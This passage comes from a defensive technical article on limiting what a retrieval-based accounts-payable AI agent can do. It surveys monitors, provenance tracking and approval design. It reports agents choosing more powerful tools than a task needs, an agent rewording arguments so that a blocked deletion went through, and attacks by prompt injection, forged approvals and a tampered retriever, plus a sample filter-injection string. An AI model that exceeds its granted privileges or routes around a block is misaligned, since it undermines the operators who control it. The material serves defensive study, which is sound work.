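If a false record gets past all these checks, the damage depends on what each part of the system has permission to do. The accounts-payable assistant needs limits on both the retrieval service, which holds the company's documents, and the language model, which can send email and make payments.

### Restricting the retrieval service

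The search program only needs to read the index, so it should connect to the vector database with a read-only account. The ingestion program needs to write, so it should have a separate account whose password the search program can't access. An intruder who takes over the search program then can't overwrite a vector or delete the record of Orrin Paper Ltd. They can still return false results, but only until the operator replaces the program. Neither account needs permission to change the embedding model's files.

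The retrieval service should also hold only the secrets it uses. The Langflow attackers took keys the software could reach, and CVE-2026-45829 would expose a ChromaDB server's keys in the same way. If the retrieval service ran on the same machine as the payment tool, with the payment key in a shared settings file, an intruder could use the key to pay themselves without misleading the language model.

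A service with several customers needs to keep their data apart, and the ChromaDB flaws show that the database's own checks can fail to do so. A separate database for each customer, with its own password, costs more to run, but a compromised search program can then expose or corrupt only one customer's documents.

### Checking permissions before the search

Employees of the same company may have permission to read different documents. The system can enforce these permissions by searching all documents and then dropping forbidden passages from the top-k, or by searching only the documents the employee is permitted to read.

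Filtering afterwards wastes places in the results. Suppose a user may read a share a of the documents, and these are spread evenly through the ranking. A search that takes the top k passages and then filters them leaves k × a on average, and the chance that it leaves none is:

P(none) = (1 − a)ᵏ

If the user may read 20 per cent of the documents and the system retrieves ten passages before filtering by permission, two remain on average, and about 11 per cent of searches return nothing. A tampered embedding model can make this much worse by filling the top ten with forbidden documents, which the filter then removes. If the system filters first, the model can rank only the documents the user may read.

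The operator can use the same filter to limit each search to what the task needs. To pay invoice 4471, the assistant needs only documents about the supplier, Orrin Paper Ltd. Ordinary software can take the supplier number from the company's purchase order and restrict the search to documents with that number. A tampered embedding model then can't make the search return the record of Orrin Paper Services Ltd, because that record isn't among the candidates. It can still rank one of Orrin Paper Ltd's documents too low for the search to return it.

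This protection depends on the database applying the filter. Compromised database software can ignore the filter, and an intruder who can edit metadata can change a document's supplier number or access label. A separate program should therefore use the document's identifier to check each returned passage against the company's permissions system, and remove any that are forbidden. This check can't recover passages that the database failed to return.

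Two flaws in Spring AI, CVE-2026-22729 and CVE-2026-22730, show how a filter can fail even when nobody has tampered with the database. In both, the framework inserted user-supplied values into filters without escaping special characters. The first flaw affected filters in JSONPath, a query language for structured data, and the second affected SQL filters for MariaDB.

For example, suppose an application builds this filter and inserts the supplier name that the user types:

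`department == 'finance' AND supplier == '[name]'`

A user who types `x' OR department != 'x` turns it into:

`department == 'finance' AND supplier == 'x' OR department != 'x'`

Query languages normally apply AND before OR, so the filter now accepts every document whose department isn't called "x". The application still checks permissions on every search, but the user has changed what the check allows.

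To prevent this, the application should pass the user's value to the database separately from the filter, so the database can't interpret it as part of the filter. It should take the user's department from the login session, never from the request. A read-only database account also limits the damage. SecureLayer7 found that a malformed filter could wipe a whole Spring AI vector store, which would have failed if the account had lacked permission to delete.

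Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, accidentally ran into a similar failure while testing a program that adds a policy's filter to an agent's own query. Their simulated database mishandled the combined query in 116 trials, and in 65 of these it applied a broader filter than it should have. They argue that software should refuse the query if it can't guarantee that both conditions apply.

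### Agents often choose more powerful tools than they need

In June, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven language models would keep to the narrowest tool that would do the job. Their paper, *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, used 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could complete it, three of which gave the model more power than it needed. In one task, the model could enrol a student on a course through an adviser's form or force the entry with an administrator's tool that skipped the usual checks.

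The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would have worked. The researchers counted a model as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. The problem got worse after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

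These rates are probably higher than in normal use, where tools fail less often. But an attacker who controls the retriever can cause failures. If searches for a supplier keep returning useless passages, a model that has a tool for exporting the whole supplier table may use that instead.

Yang and colleagues told models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before moving to a stronger one. This helped, but less so once the ordinary tools had started to fail. Training worked better. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cautious tool choice, then rewarded it for completing tasks with ordinary tools. Its rate fell to 27 per cent, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. A small reasoning model trained in the same way reached 19 per cent.

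Ordinary safety training didn't reliably help. A method that made two small models much more likely to refuse harmful requests lowered one model's rate from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent and raised the other's from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. A request to enrol a student isn't harmful, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to avoid using an administrator's tool for the task.

Even the best of the trained models chose too powerful a tool in nearly one in five tasks, so an operator needs limits that don't depend on the model's choices.

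### Five limits on the model's tools

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should decide whether to permit each tool call, instead of granting one broad credential at the start. For the accounts-payable assistant, the operator can set limits at five levels.

The broadest limit is on which tools the model is given. The assistant has no reason to create suppliers or change their bank details, so it shouldn't have tools that do either. The software also has to refuse calls to hidden tools, because the model might generate a tool's name or copy it from a retrieved passage.

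An assistant may need a tool for one task but not for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. One skill, "deep-work", could graph the user's working hours, but it also sent a report to an outside Telegram account. That might be legitimate if the user asked for it, but not if the user only wanted to see the graph. The researchers found actions that went beyond the user's task in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or nearly 10 per cent. They then changed a set of skills so that such actions ran only when the task called for them. This cut the number of these actions by 89 per cent, and every legitimate task in the test still worked.

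The third level covers a tool's arguments, the values that the model fills in. Permission to make a payment is much broader if the model can enter any account and amount than if it can only pay one invoice to one account.

Limiting what a tool returns protects information the model doesn't need. Millstone and colleagues measured how much each layer of filtering adds. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, controls on whole records prevented data leaks and forbidden actions in 46.7 per cent of trials. Removing sensitive fields from the permitted records raised this to 69.4 per cent. Masking other fields and restricting what the agent could write raised it to 88.6 per cent, and masking patterns such as passwords in free text raised it to 100 per cent.

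The software can remove a field only if it knows which fields the tool returns. Millstone and colleagues report that only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers came with a description of their output. A retrieved passage is even harder to filter, because it is usually plain text. An agent can also infer hidden values. In one trial, an agent couldn't see customers' email addresses but could search by them, and it worked out parts of the addresses from the number of matches.

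The last level applies when the model passes part of a job to a second model, called a sub-agent. The sub-agent should have no more authority than the model that called it, and normally much less. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), Zhang, Su and colleagues propose a short-lived agent for each task. It receives only the data the task needs and shuts down afterwards, so an instruction injected into one task can't affect the next.

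A sub-agent with its own authority needs a further limit. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, installed a malicious web-search agent beside a trusted agent that controlled a smart lock. The search agent had no access to the lock, but it asked the trusted agent to open the front door, and the trusted agent did. To prevent this, another case of Hardy's confused deputy, the software has to check whether the agent making the request is itself allowed to open the door.

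### A policy for one invoice

A reference monitor is a check outside the model that every tool call must pass through. Saltzer and Schroeder called this requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access, including repeated ones. The monitor needs a policy, a list of the calls it may allow. A policy for "pay invoice 4471 from Orrin Paper Ltd" might look like this.

| Tool | Calls the monitor allows |
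|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Invoice 4471 only |
| Search supplier records | Documents with the supplier number on the purchase order, up to five passages |
| Make a payment | One payment for invoice 4471, for no more than the amount on the purchase order, to the bank account that the finance system lists for that supplier |
| Send an email | None, because this task doesn't require one |
| Any other tool | None |

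In the normal case, the search returns the record of Orrin Paper Ltd, and the model proposes a payment of £1,840 to the account ending 3318. The monitor handles the call as follows:

1. It receives the name of the tool and the arguments, and finds the policy for the employee's task.
2. It looks up the purchase order in the finance system and finds supplier number 1182 and a limit of £1,840.
3. It looks up supplier 1182 in the same system and finds the account ending 3318.
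4. It confirms that the invoice, amount and account all match, and that the assistant hasn't already paid.
5. It passes the call to the payment system with a credential that the model never sees.

Now suppose an intruder controls the database software, which ignores the supplier filter and returns the record of Orrin Paper Services Ltd. The model proposes the same payment to the account ending 9054. The first three steps give the same results. At the fourth step, the account doesn't match, so the monitor refuses the call and alerts a member of staff. A rule that permitted payment to any approved supplier would have allowed the payment.

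The monitor never reads the retrieved passage, so it doesn't matter how convincing the passage is or whether the embedding model has a backdoor. An injected instruction to email the company's payment history fails too, because the policy allows no email. The monitor's trusted computing base includes the finance system, the employee's login and the monitor's own code, and an attacker who controls any of these can still get a payment through.

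### How five systems make and enforce policies

Someone has to write a policy for every task the assistant might do. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this work.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules on tool names and arguments, much like those in the table above, and blocks any call that no rule matches. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

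In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list tells the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and send the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy-writing model proposes adding the tools needed to do this. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the messaging rule to allow messages to that name only.

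MiniScope works with permissions that already exist. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets users grant programs limited access through permissions called scopes. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope works out which scopes contain others, then uses optimisation to choose the set with the lowest weight. Someone has to assign the weights because some permissions have no natural order. For example, reading every supplier record isn't clearly more or less dangerous than editing one. OAuth scopes are often too coarse for the accounts-payable problem, since a scope that permits payments might not specify an account.

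AgenTRIM, which Surapani and colleagues also review, filters the tools available to the model at each step. It would remove the email tool while the assistant pays an invoice, but it wouldn't stop the attack on Orrin Paper, which uses the payment tool at the step that requires it.

SEAgent, published by Ji and colleagues in January 2026, uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program. The operator labels each tool, agent and database by how trustworthy or sensitive it is, and SEAgent records how information flows between them. One rule blocks any tool above low sensitivity if information from an untrusted database led to the call. Unlike Progent, SEAgent allows a call that no rule covers, so an operator who forgets to label a new payment tool may leave it unprotected.

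Millstone and colleagues at the software company Redpanda Data place their checks at a trusted boundary between the agent and its tools. The data owner sets the maximum access, and the agent's developer can only reduce it. The boundary can also narrow a query before it reaches the database and remove fields from the result.

The table shows how three of the systems performed. AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench are collections of simulated tasks with attacks hidden in them. Ji and colleagues tested retrieval poisoning by placing malicious instructions in the text that a search returned.

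| System | Test | Attacks or failures without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% |
| SEAgent | Retrieval poisoning | 50% to 80%, depending on the type of harm | 0% |
| Trusted tool boundary | Simulated Jira and ServiceNow, two workplace systems | 57.6% | 0.2% |

The last row uses a broader measure than the others, because Millstone and colleagues counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the model, even if the model never repeated it. Forbidden actions were much rarer, at 5.5 per cent without the boundary and none with it. The agents in both groups had instructions to protect the data, so the results also show how little those instructions achieved. A reviewing model that checked the agent's messages did no better, with a failure rate of 58.6 per cent, because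 it acted only after the tools had run.

The systems also differ in how much useful work they prevent. Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained the agent's usefulness on both benchmarks. With SEAgent, the share of correct tool calls fell from 79 to 71 per cent on tasks that used two tools, but rose slightly on simpler and more complex tasks. In a separate test with SEAgent's memory component switched on, the average fell from 73 to 68 per cent.

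With the trusted tool boundary, the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent, but the share they completed without breaking a rule or revealing protected information rose from 22.0 to 58.9 per cent. Twelve of the 71 tasks required something that the policy prohibited or held for a decision. Agents completed none of these and about 73 per cent of the other 59. The researchers chose tasks in which the policy would usually have to act, so the completion rate would probably fall less in ordinary work.

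None of these tests included a tampered embedding model. Most of the attacks relied on malicious instructions, whereas the attack on Orrin Paper needs only a genuine record in the wrong place. SEAgent's result of zero also depends on correct labels. If the company labels its supplier records as trusted, the rule against untrusted databases never applies to them.

### When tampered passages change the policy

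Retrieved passages can mislead a model that reads them while writing a policy, just as they can mislead the model the policy is meant to restrain. In March 2026, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warned that malicious text in a tool's results could lead Progent to relax its policy.

The version of Progent from May 2026 has a safeguard against this. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, a solver, which is a program that can decide such logical questions exactly, checks whether:

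A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the update needs approval. Suppose an email that the agent reads for Alice's list contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The policy-writing model might follow the instruction and propose adding the email tool, but the solver would classify this as an expansion. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6 per cent of updates needed approval. An operator can set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, but this removes the protection.

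This safeguard doesn't stop a tampered retriever from causing a policy to be narrowed to the wrong values. Suppose the first policy allows one payment to any approved supplier, and the policy-writing model is supposed to add the exact account once the assistant has found it. The search returns the record of Orrin Paper Services Ltd, so the model restricts payments to the account ending 9054. Because the new policy allows fewer calls, Progent would apply it without human approval. The monitor would then allow the fraudulent payment and refuse the correct one.

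Shi and colleagues don't test this case, but it follows from their rule. The solver compares two sets of permitted calls but cannot determine which set is right.

One solution is to limit the system's authority before it reads any documents. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for programming agents. CapScope sets the maximum authority for the whole task before any stored files or tool results are available, so text planted by an attacker can't affect it. Sub-agents then receive their authority from within that maximum.

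Setting the limit before the search helps only if the limit is narrow. A limit of "any approved supplier" still includes the attacker's account. For invoice 4471, the software can limit payment to the exact account because the purchase order and the finance system provide it without a search. When no such record exists, the operator has to track where the account number came from or ask a person to approve the payment.

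### What fixed policies block

An operator can avoid the problem by having people write the policies and never letting a model change them. But a fixed policy can't adapt to legitimate requests that its authors didn't foresee.

SEAgent's rule for retrieved text can be awkward to apply. The supplier records include forms that suppliers send in, so a cautious operator would label the database as untrusted. SEAgent would then block every payment that followed a supplier search, and making those payments is the assistant's whole job. Labelling the database as trusted would allow the payments but remove the protection.

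The operator could instead have SEAgent prompt the user each time. One option, "Always allow this pattern", creates a permanent exception, so an employee who chose it to save time could disable the check for later invoices too.

Fixed rules can also contain mistakes. Millstone and colleagues point out that their system will enforce a maximum even if the data owner has set it too high. *Extending the Formalism* similarly notes that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules.

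A strict policy doesn't have to block so much useful work. *Ajar* (2026) tested five defences on AgentDojo with calls that a task needed and calls that it didn't, to measure how much excess privilege each defence left. Two of them allowed almost the same share of unnecessary calls, weighted by potential harm, but their completion rates for ordinary tasks differed by 37 percentage points. Much of the lost work therefore came from how a defence drew its limits rather than how tight they were. Excess privilege also changed when a different model made the decisions, and even between identical runs, so an operator shouldn't rely on a single test.

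Employees use the accounts-payable assistant to pay invoices in much the same way every day, so the finance department can write one template and have software fill in the invoice, supplier and account from its own records. Few legitimate payments would fall outside the template, and staff can make those by hand.

Questions such as "which suppliers have complained about late payment?" are harder to predict, and a fixed list of permitted searches would block many of them. For these questions, the operator can allow a wider range of searches and remove the payment and email tools. A tampered retriever could still cause a wrong answer, but the assistant couldn't make a payment or send an email based on it.

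## Authorising consequential actions

Once the assistant has payment and email tools, the operator needs a rule for when a tool call may go ahead. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give one in *AIRGuard*: "Data can inform; only authority can authorize." The assistant can learn which bank account a supplier uses from a retrieved passage, but permission to pay has to come from the employee's request, the company's policy or somebody's explicit consent.

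Qin and colleagues call breaking this rule "authority confusion". For example, a document might describe an outside web address as an "audit" endpoint, but that description doesn't authorise an agent to send reports there. Sending a report is normal office work, so a filter for harmful requests is unlikely to stop it.

Tool permissions alone can't stop the accounts-payable assistant from making a fraudulent payment, because it is supposed to make payments. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and a malicious message from another source tells the agent to use a different account. The two payments differ only in their recipient, so a list of permitted tools can't distinguish them. In one test, the share of successful attacks rose from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent when the system's checks on tool arguments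 were switched off.

Surapani and colleagues recommend consulting two records at every tool call, one showing who delegated authority to whom and the other showing where the content behind the call came from.

### How provenance tracking works

Provenance tracking keeps the second record by attaching a label to every value. Combined with rules about where labelled values may go, it is called information-flow control. For the accounts-payable assistant, it works like this:

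1. The software labels each value as it enters the system. The request gets the label "employee", the invoice gets "outside document" and a search result gets "supplier directory".
2. When a program computes something from labelled values, the result inherits their labels. An account number cut from a supplier record keeps the label "supplier directory".
3. Before a tool runs, the reference monitor compares the label on each argument with a rule for that argument. The payment rule might accept an account number only from the supplier directory.

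Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, define exactly how labels combine. Each label has a sensitivity level s, a set of categories C and a trust flag t, which is either true or false. For two inputs, the combined label is:

(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)

When a program combines two inputs, the result is as sensitive as the more sensitive input, belongs to every category that either input belongs to, and is trusted only if both inputs are. For example, if the program combines a trusted internal supplier record with an untrusted public invoice, the result is internal and untrusted.

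Labels describe a value's history, so two identical values can have different labels. If the same account number appears in the supplier directory and on an invoice, a rule about origins can accept the copy from the directory and refuse the one from the invoice.

The monitor has to check each argument separately. A payment's amount normally comes from an invoice, which is an outside document. A single combined label for all the arguments would therefore mark every payment as untrusted, and the monitor would have to block them all or ignore the label.

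Language models make the second step difficult. Because a model reads all its input as one text, nobody can reliably tell which part produced a given word of the output. The cautious choice is to mark everything the model writes as untrusted once it has read one untrusted passage, but then an assistant that reads an untrusted invoice at the start of each task would produce only untrusted values.

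### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this problem by using two language models. As Li, Cao and Xiao describe it, one model plans the task from the user's request, and a second, quarantined model processes untrusted data. A custom interpreter carries out the plan one instruction at a time and tracks where each value came from and who may read it.

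For invoice 4471, the planning model would write a short program that reads the invoice, searches for Orrin Paper Ltd, extracts the account number and makes the payment. It would write this program with no retrieved text in its input, so an instruction hidden in a supplier record couldn't add a step that emails the company's payment history to an outsider.

FIDES, also from 2025, attaches a list of permitted readers to each value. If only finance staff may read a supplier's record, a rule on the email tool can stop the assistant from sending it to anyone else. Shivakumar and colleagues report that FIDES comes with a proof that untrusted data can't steer the agent's planning (integrity) and another that the system doesn't directly copy secret data to people who may not read it (secrecy). Neither proof shows that a trusted source has supplied the right value.

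Li, Cao and Xiao tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks with hidden attacks, using the Qwen3-max model for both roles. No attacks succeeded, whereas 21.2 per cent succeeded against an undefended agent. But the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3 to 43.1 per cent. On a subset of 200 cases, the average time rose from 6.31 to 81.7 seconds because CaMeL repeatedly calls a language model to write code. The researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own system, so an independent test would be useful.

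### Four systems from 2026

ToolFence, the system that Li, Cao and Xiao built, also plans before it reads untrusted text, but it leaves the agent's normal way of working in place. A separate language model reads only the user's request and the operator's approved tool descriptions. It lists the calls the task should need and gives every argument one of three bindings:

- An attested argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record that the software fixed before the task began.
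- A derived argument must appear in the output of a named tool during the current session.
- A free argument can take any value, because it doesn't affect what the call is authorised to do.

Ordinary software then checks each call against the list, which also limits how many times the agent may make it. If the agent needs a call that isn't on the list, another language model decides whether to add it. In one test, the share of tasks that agents completed under attack fell from 44.3 to 35.8 per cent without this step.

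Attackers can also exploit the extra step. In AgentLAB, a test in which attackers spread their instructions over many records, 29.4 per cent of attacks still succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3 per cent with no defence. Li, Cao and Xiao explain that such an attack can make a malicious action look like a necessary part of the task, so the reviewing model may approve too broad a permission. Someone who controls the retriever could easily spread instructions this way, because they choose what every search returns.

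AIRGuard records who granted each permission, which targets it covers and when it expires. A web page or a tool's output can never grant permission. Permissions for a single step can be narrower than those for the whole task but not wider. AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive actions and can inspect, isolate or block a call if the estimate is high, but an unauthorised call is unacceptable even if the estimate is low.

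Qin and colleagues argue that tracking the source of a tool-call argument isn't enough by itself. An email address can come from a reliable document and still belong to someone the user never asked the agent to contact.

Agenra uses a program with machine-checked proofs to enforce rules that people write in advance. One kind of rule names the exact lookup that must supply an argument, including the tool, the search terms and the field to read. If a later lookup returns a different value, Agenra rejects both values for the rest of the task.

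Agenra also checks whether a rule change would break legitimate work. Suppose a policy allows one payment to Fenner Inks and, separately, one to Orrin Paper. A manager then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. Agenra always uses the first permission that fits, so a payment to Orrin Paper uses up the widened permission and a later payment to Fenner Inks fails. The new rules would also let the assistant pay Orrin Paper twice. Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra on 51 policy changes. It certified all 21 that kept every existing sequence of calls working and none of the 30 that broke one. The certificate doesn't cover safety, since a change can preserve all existing work and still allow a forbidden second payment.

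The fourth system, *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), keeps its own ledger of approvals and uses no language model to make decisions. It tracks data by storing fragments of the text an agent reads and searching for them in later tool calls. This requires no change to the agent's code, but the tracking fails if the agent rewords the text. In one test, AGATE blocked a call in a mailbox-cleaning task, but the agent rewrote the arguments and a later call to the permanent-deletion tool went through.

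The table shows results for the systems with comparable figures. The tests differ, so only the first two rows allow a direct comparison.

| System and test | Successful attacks: undefended | Defended | Ordinary tasks completed: undefended | Defended | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo with Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 43.1% | 13 times as long |
| ToolFence, AgentDojo with Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% | 1.6 times as long |
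| AIRGuard, AgentTrap with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% | 5.5% | 88% | 84% | No figure |
| AIRGuard, DTAP-150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 1% | 90% | 72% | No figure |
| Agenra, sending a report with a Qwen model | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 22 milliseconds to set up a task |

AgentTrap contains 91 attacks, many of them hidden in add-on skills and scripts, and 50 ordinary tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 attacks and 50 ordinary tasks in areas such as finance and law. On DTAP-150, a language model judged AIRGuard clearly overcautious in 18 per cent of the ordinary tasks. Putting AIRGuard's policy in the model's prompt, without software to enforce it, avoided this problem but did little to stop attacks. With GPT-5.4-mini, the prompt alone reduced successful attacks from 22 to 17 per cent, while the full system reduced them to 4 per cent.

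Agenra's trials with live agents were small, and a simpler guard the researchers wrote by hand stopped the same attacks. Under attack, the Qwen agent finished its real task in 5 of 20 cases, whether or not it had a guard. In separate trials with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even against an unguarded agent, so those trials couldn't show any benefit from guarding the agent.

AGATE's results are harder to interpret. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues ran 12 business scenarios on two platforms and looked for the tool call that each attack aimed to cause. The call appeared in all 12 scenarios on a platform where AGATE could only record what happened, and in 2 on a platform where it could block calls. One of those two was a legitimate message. The platforms also differed in other ways, so AGATE's blocking may not explain the whole difference. AGATE refused at least one call in 6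 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, usually because the agent had reused text, even though it had a good reason to. The researchers measured how fast AGATE could replay stored logs but not how much it delays an agent.

ToolFence had fewer false refusals in a test of 512 proposed calls. It accepted all 227 legitimate calls and only 5 of the 285 unauthorised ones. Checking only the choice of tool would have let through 254 of the unauthorised calls. All five mistakes came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. An employee who copied bank details from a fraudulent email into a request would defeat the check in the same way.

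### When the trusted record is the wrong one

Most attacks in these tests used malicious text, and none used a tampered embedding model. Suppose the company trusts its supplier directory and requires every account number to come from it. The table shows how this rule would treat four account numbers.

| Where the account number came from | Label | Decision | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
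| A forged invoice | Outside document | Refuse | Nobody |
| An instruction hidden in an attachment | Outside document | Refuse | Nobody |
| The record of Orrin Paper Ltd, from a working retriever | Supplier directory | Allow | Orrin Paper Ltd |
| The record of Orrin Paper Services Ltd, from a tampered retriever | Supplier directory | Allow | The attacker |

In the last row, every label is correct, but the label doesn't show whether the record belongs to the supplier that the employee named.

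Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a directory under an attacker's control "can return the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its installed lookup rule." Agenra's protection against conflicting results doesn't help, because a tampered retriever can return the same wrong record every time.

The other designs have the same weakness if the operator treats the search as a trusted source. CaMeL's plan would be correct, but its search step would supply the wrong account. A derived binding in ToolFence would accept the account because it appeared in the output of the named tool. AIRGuard would allow the payment if its permission covered all approved suppliers. In AGATE, the text would move from a permitted source to a permitted destination. These conclusions follow from the designs' rules, and nobody has tested them with a tampered retriever.

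Labelling the whole directory as untrusted would stop the attack, but it would also block every payment that used the directory. The directory is accurate, and the fault lies in how the system chose the record. An operator could therefore label values selected by a similarity search and forbid them in the account argument of a payment.

The account number then has to come from an exact lookup in the finance system. In Agenra, the operator can name that lookup as the only source for the argument. In ToolFence, the software can fetch the account number before the task starts and make it an attested value. Both systems would block a payment to the attacker's account.

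The exact lookup gives no protection if the language model takes the supplier number from the retrieved record instead of the purchase order. The model would then query the finance system for the account of Orrin Paper Services Ltd, and the lookup, though working correctly, would return the attacker's account.

When no reliable record exists, for example because a supplier is new or has just changed banks, an employee can confirm the details through a second channel, such as a phone call. The phone number also has to come from outside the search. If the employee calls the number on the retrieved record of Orrin Paper Services Ltd, the attacker will answer and confirm the account.

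### What a person should approve

Human approval is best kept for consequential actions that software can't fully check against a reliable record, because approving every tool call would be slow and most calls do little harm. The assistant could pay an invoice automatically if the account and amount match the finance system and the purchase order. A payment to a newly changed account would need a person's approval. If the proposed account contradicts the finance system, the software should refuse the payment and open an investigation rather than ask for approval, because an employee in a hurry might grant it.

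Each approval should cover one exact action. AGATE computes a digest of the tool's name and all its arguments and stores it with the approval. If the assistant later changes a payment's account or amount, the digest no longer matches and the approval doesn't apply. By default, AGATE's approvals last 30 minutes and allow three uses, but one use is safer for payments.

Agenra's optional approvals work only once, and Agenra uses up each one before it runs the tool, so the agent needs a new approval if the call fails. This is inconvenient but sensible for payments, because a payment system that returns an error may already have sent the money, and an automatic retry could pay the supplier twice.

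Binding an approval to exact arguments ensures that the assistant does what the reviewer approved, but the reviewer may still have approved the wrong action. For example, if the language model writes the approval message from the retrieved record, the message might read "Pay Orrin Paper £1,840 to the account ending 9054". The reviewer would see a familiar name and the expected amount, and would have no way to tell that the account belongs to another company.

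Ordinary software should build the approval screen. It should show the account and amount, taken directly from the proposed tool call, beside the supplier's legal name, current account and recent payments from the finance system. For a change of bank, it should also show who entered the new account and when. The reviewer can then compare the proposal with information that the retriever didn't supply.

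### Why people approve almost everything

The best figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic post, describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's data showed users approving 93 per cent of prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, puts the figure at 97 per cent.

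A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97 per cent of commands are safe, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 per cent of them. To measure attention, researchers have to include dangerous commands and count how many users reject them.

Anthropic tested how often people block dangerous commands, according to the software company Hyrax. People blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent. Their rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

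Anthropic had an interest in these results because they support its decision to let the classifier replace most manual prompts, which *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) dates to 14 August. Finance staff who approve payments may also be more careful than people who approve computer commands. But the decline over a session is a concern for any system that asks the same person the same question all day.

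The classifier probably wouldn't be as successful against the attack on Orrin Paper. Dangerous commands often look dangerous, but this payment goes to an approved supplier for the right amount.

A simple calculation shows why the number of prompts matters. Let p be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if it goes through and r the chance that a reviewer catches it. A review prevents an average loss of:

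r × p × L

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the average loss is £20,000. A reviewer who catches 17 per cent of fraudulent payments saves an average of £3.40 per review, while one who catches 5 per cent saves £1.00. If each review takes £2 of staff time, only the first reviewer saves more than the review costs. Requiring review only for payments to new or changed accounts raises the proportion of reviewed payments that are fraudulent, and the shorter queue may keep the reviewer's catch rate from falling.

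Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, and infers that people read plans more carefully than individual prompts. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, an accounts-payable team could similarly try reviewing one daily list of unusual payments instead of answering a prompt for each.

### Forged approvals

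An attacker can avoid the reviewer by making the assistant treat the action as already approved. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to process two refunds if it found a standing authorisation, and otherwise ask for confirmation. The attacker had written in the agent's memory file that the user approved such refunds indefinitely. When the operator hadn't granted general permission for any tools, AGATE blocked the refund call because its own ledger contained no such approval. If the operator had broadly permitted the refund tool, the call would have passed this check without an approval.

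A forged approval can also spread from one task to another. In a second scenario, an outside file contained a fake record of a user's approval. On both platforms tested, without AGATE running, the agent copied the record into its stored history when it merged the file. The test ended there, but a later task could mistake the record for a real approval.

To prevent this, the software should store approvals in a separate ledger that the assistant can't write to, and add an entry only when someone uses the real approval screen. On some platforms, AGATE lacks such direct evidence and infers that a user approved a call because the call was waiting for approval and then ran successfully. If the platform ran the call without prompting the user, AGATE would record an approval that never happened.

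A tampered retriever can mislead the assistant with a genuine approval for an earlier payment. The attacker's company, Orrin Paper Services Ltd, once did a small job, so the knowledge base may hold an email in which a manager agreed to pay it. The retriever could return that email when the assistant looks for permission to pay invoice 4471. The monitor should ignore the email and check the ledger, where the manager's approval covers only the earlier invoice, its amount and a date that has passed.

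## Controlling outbound network traffic

A reference monitor can refuse a tool call, but an intruder who has taken over one of the assistant's programs can bypass it by having the program open its own network connection and send the supplier records to an outside server. To prevent this, operators use egress control, rules outside the application that limit what data can leave over the network and where it can go.

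### Why the rules sit outside the application

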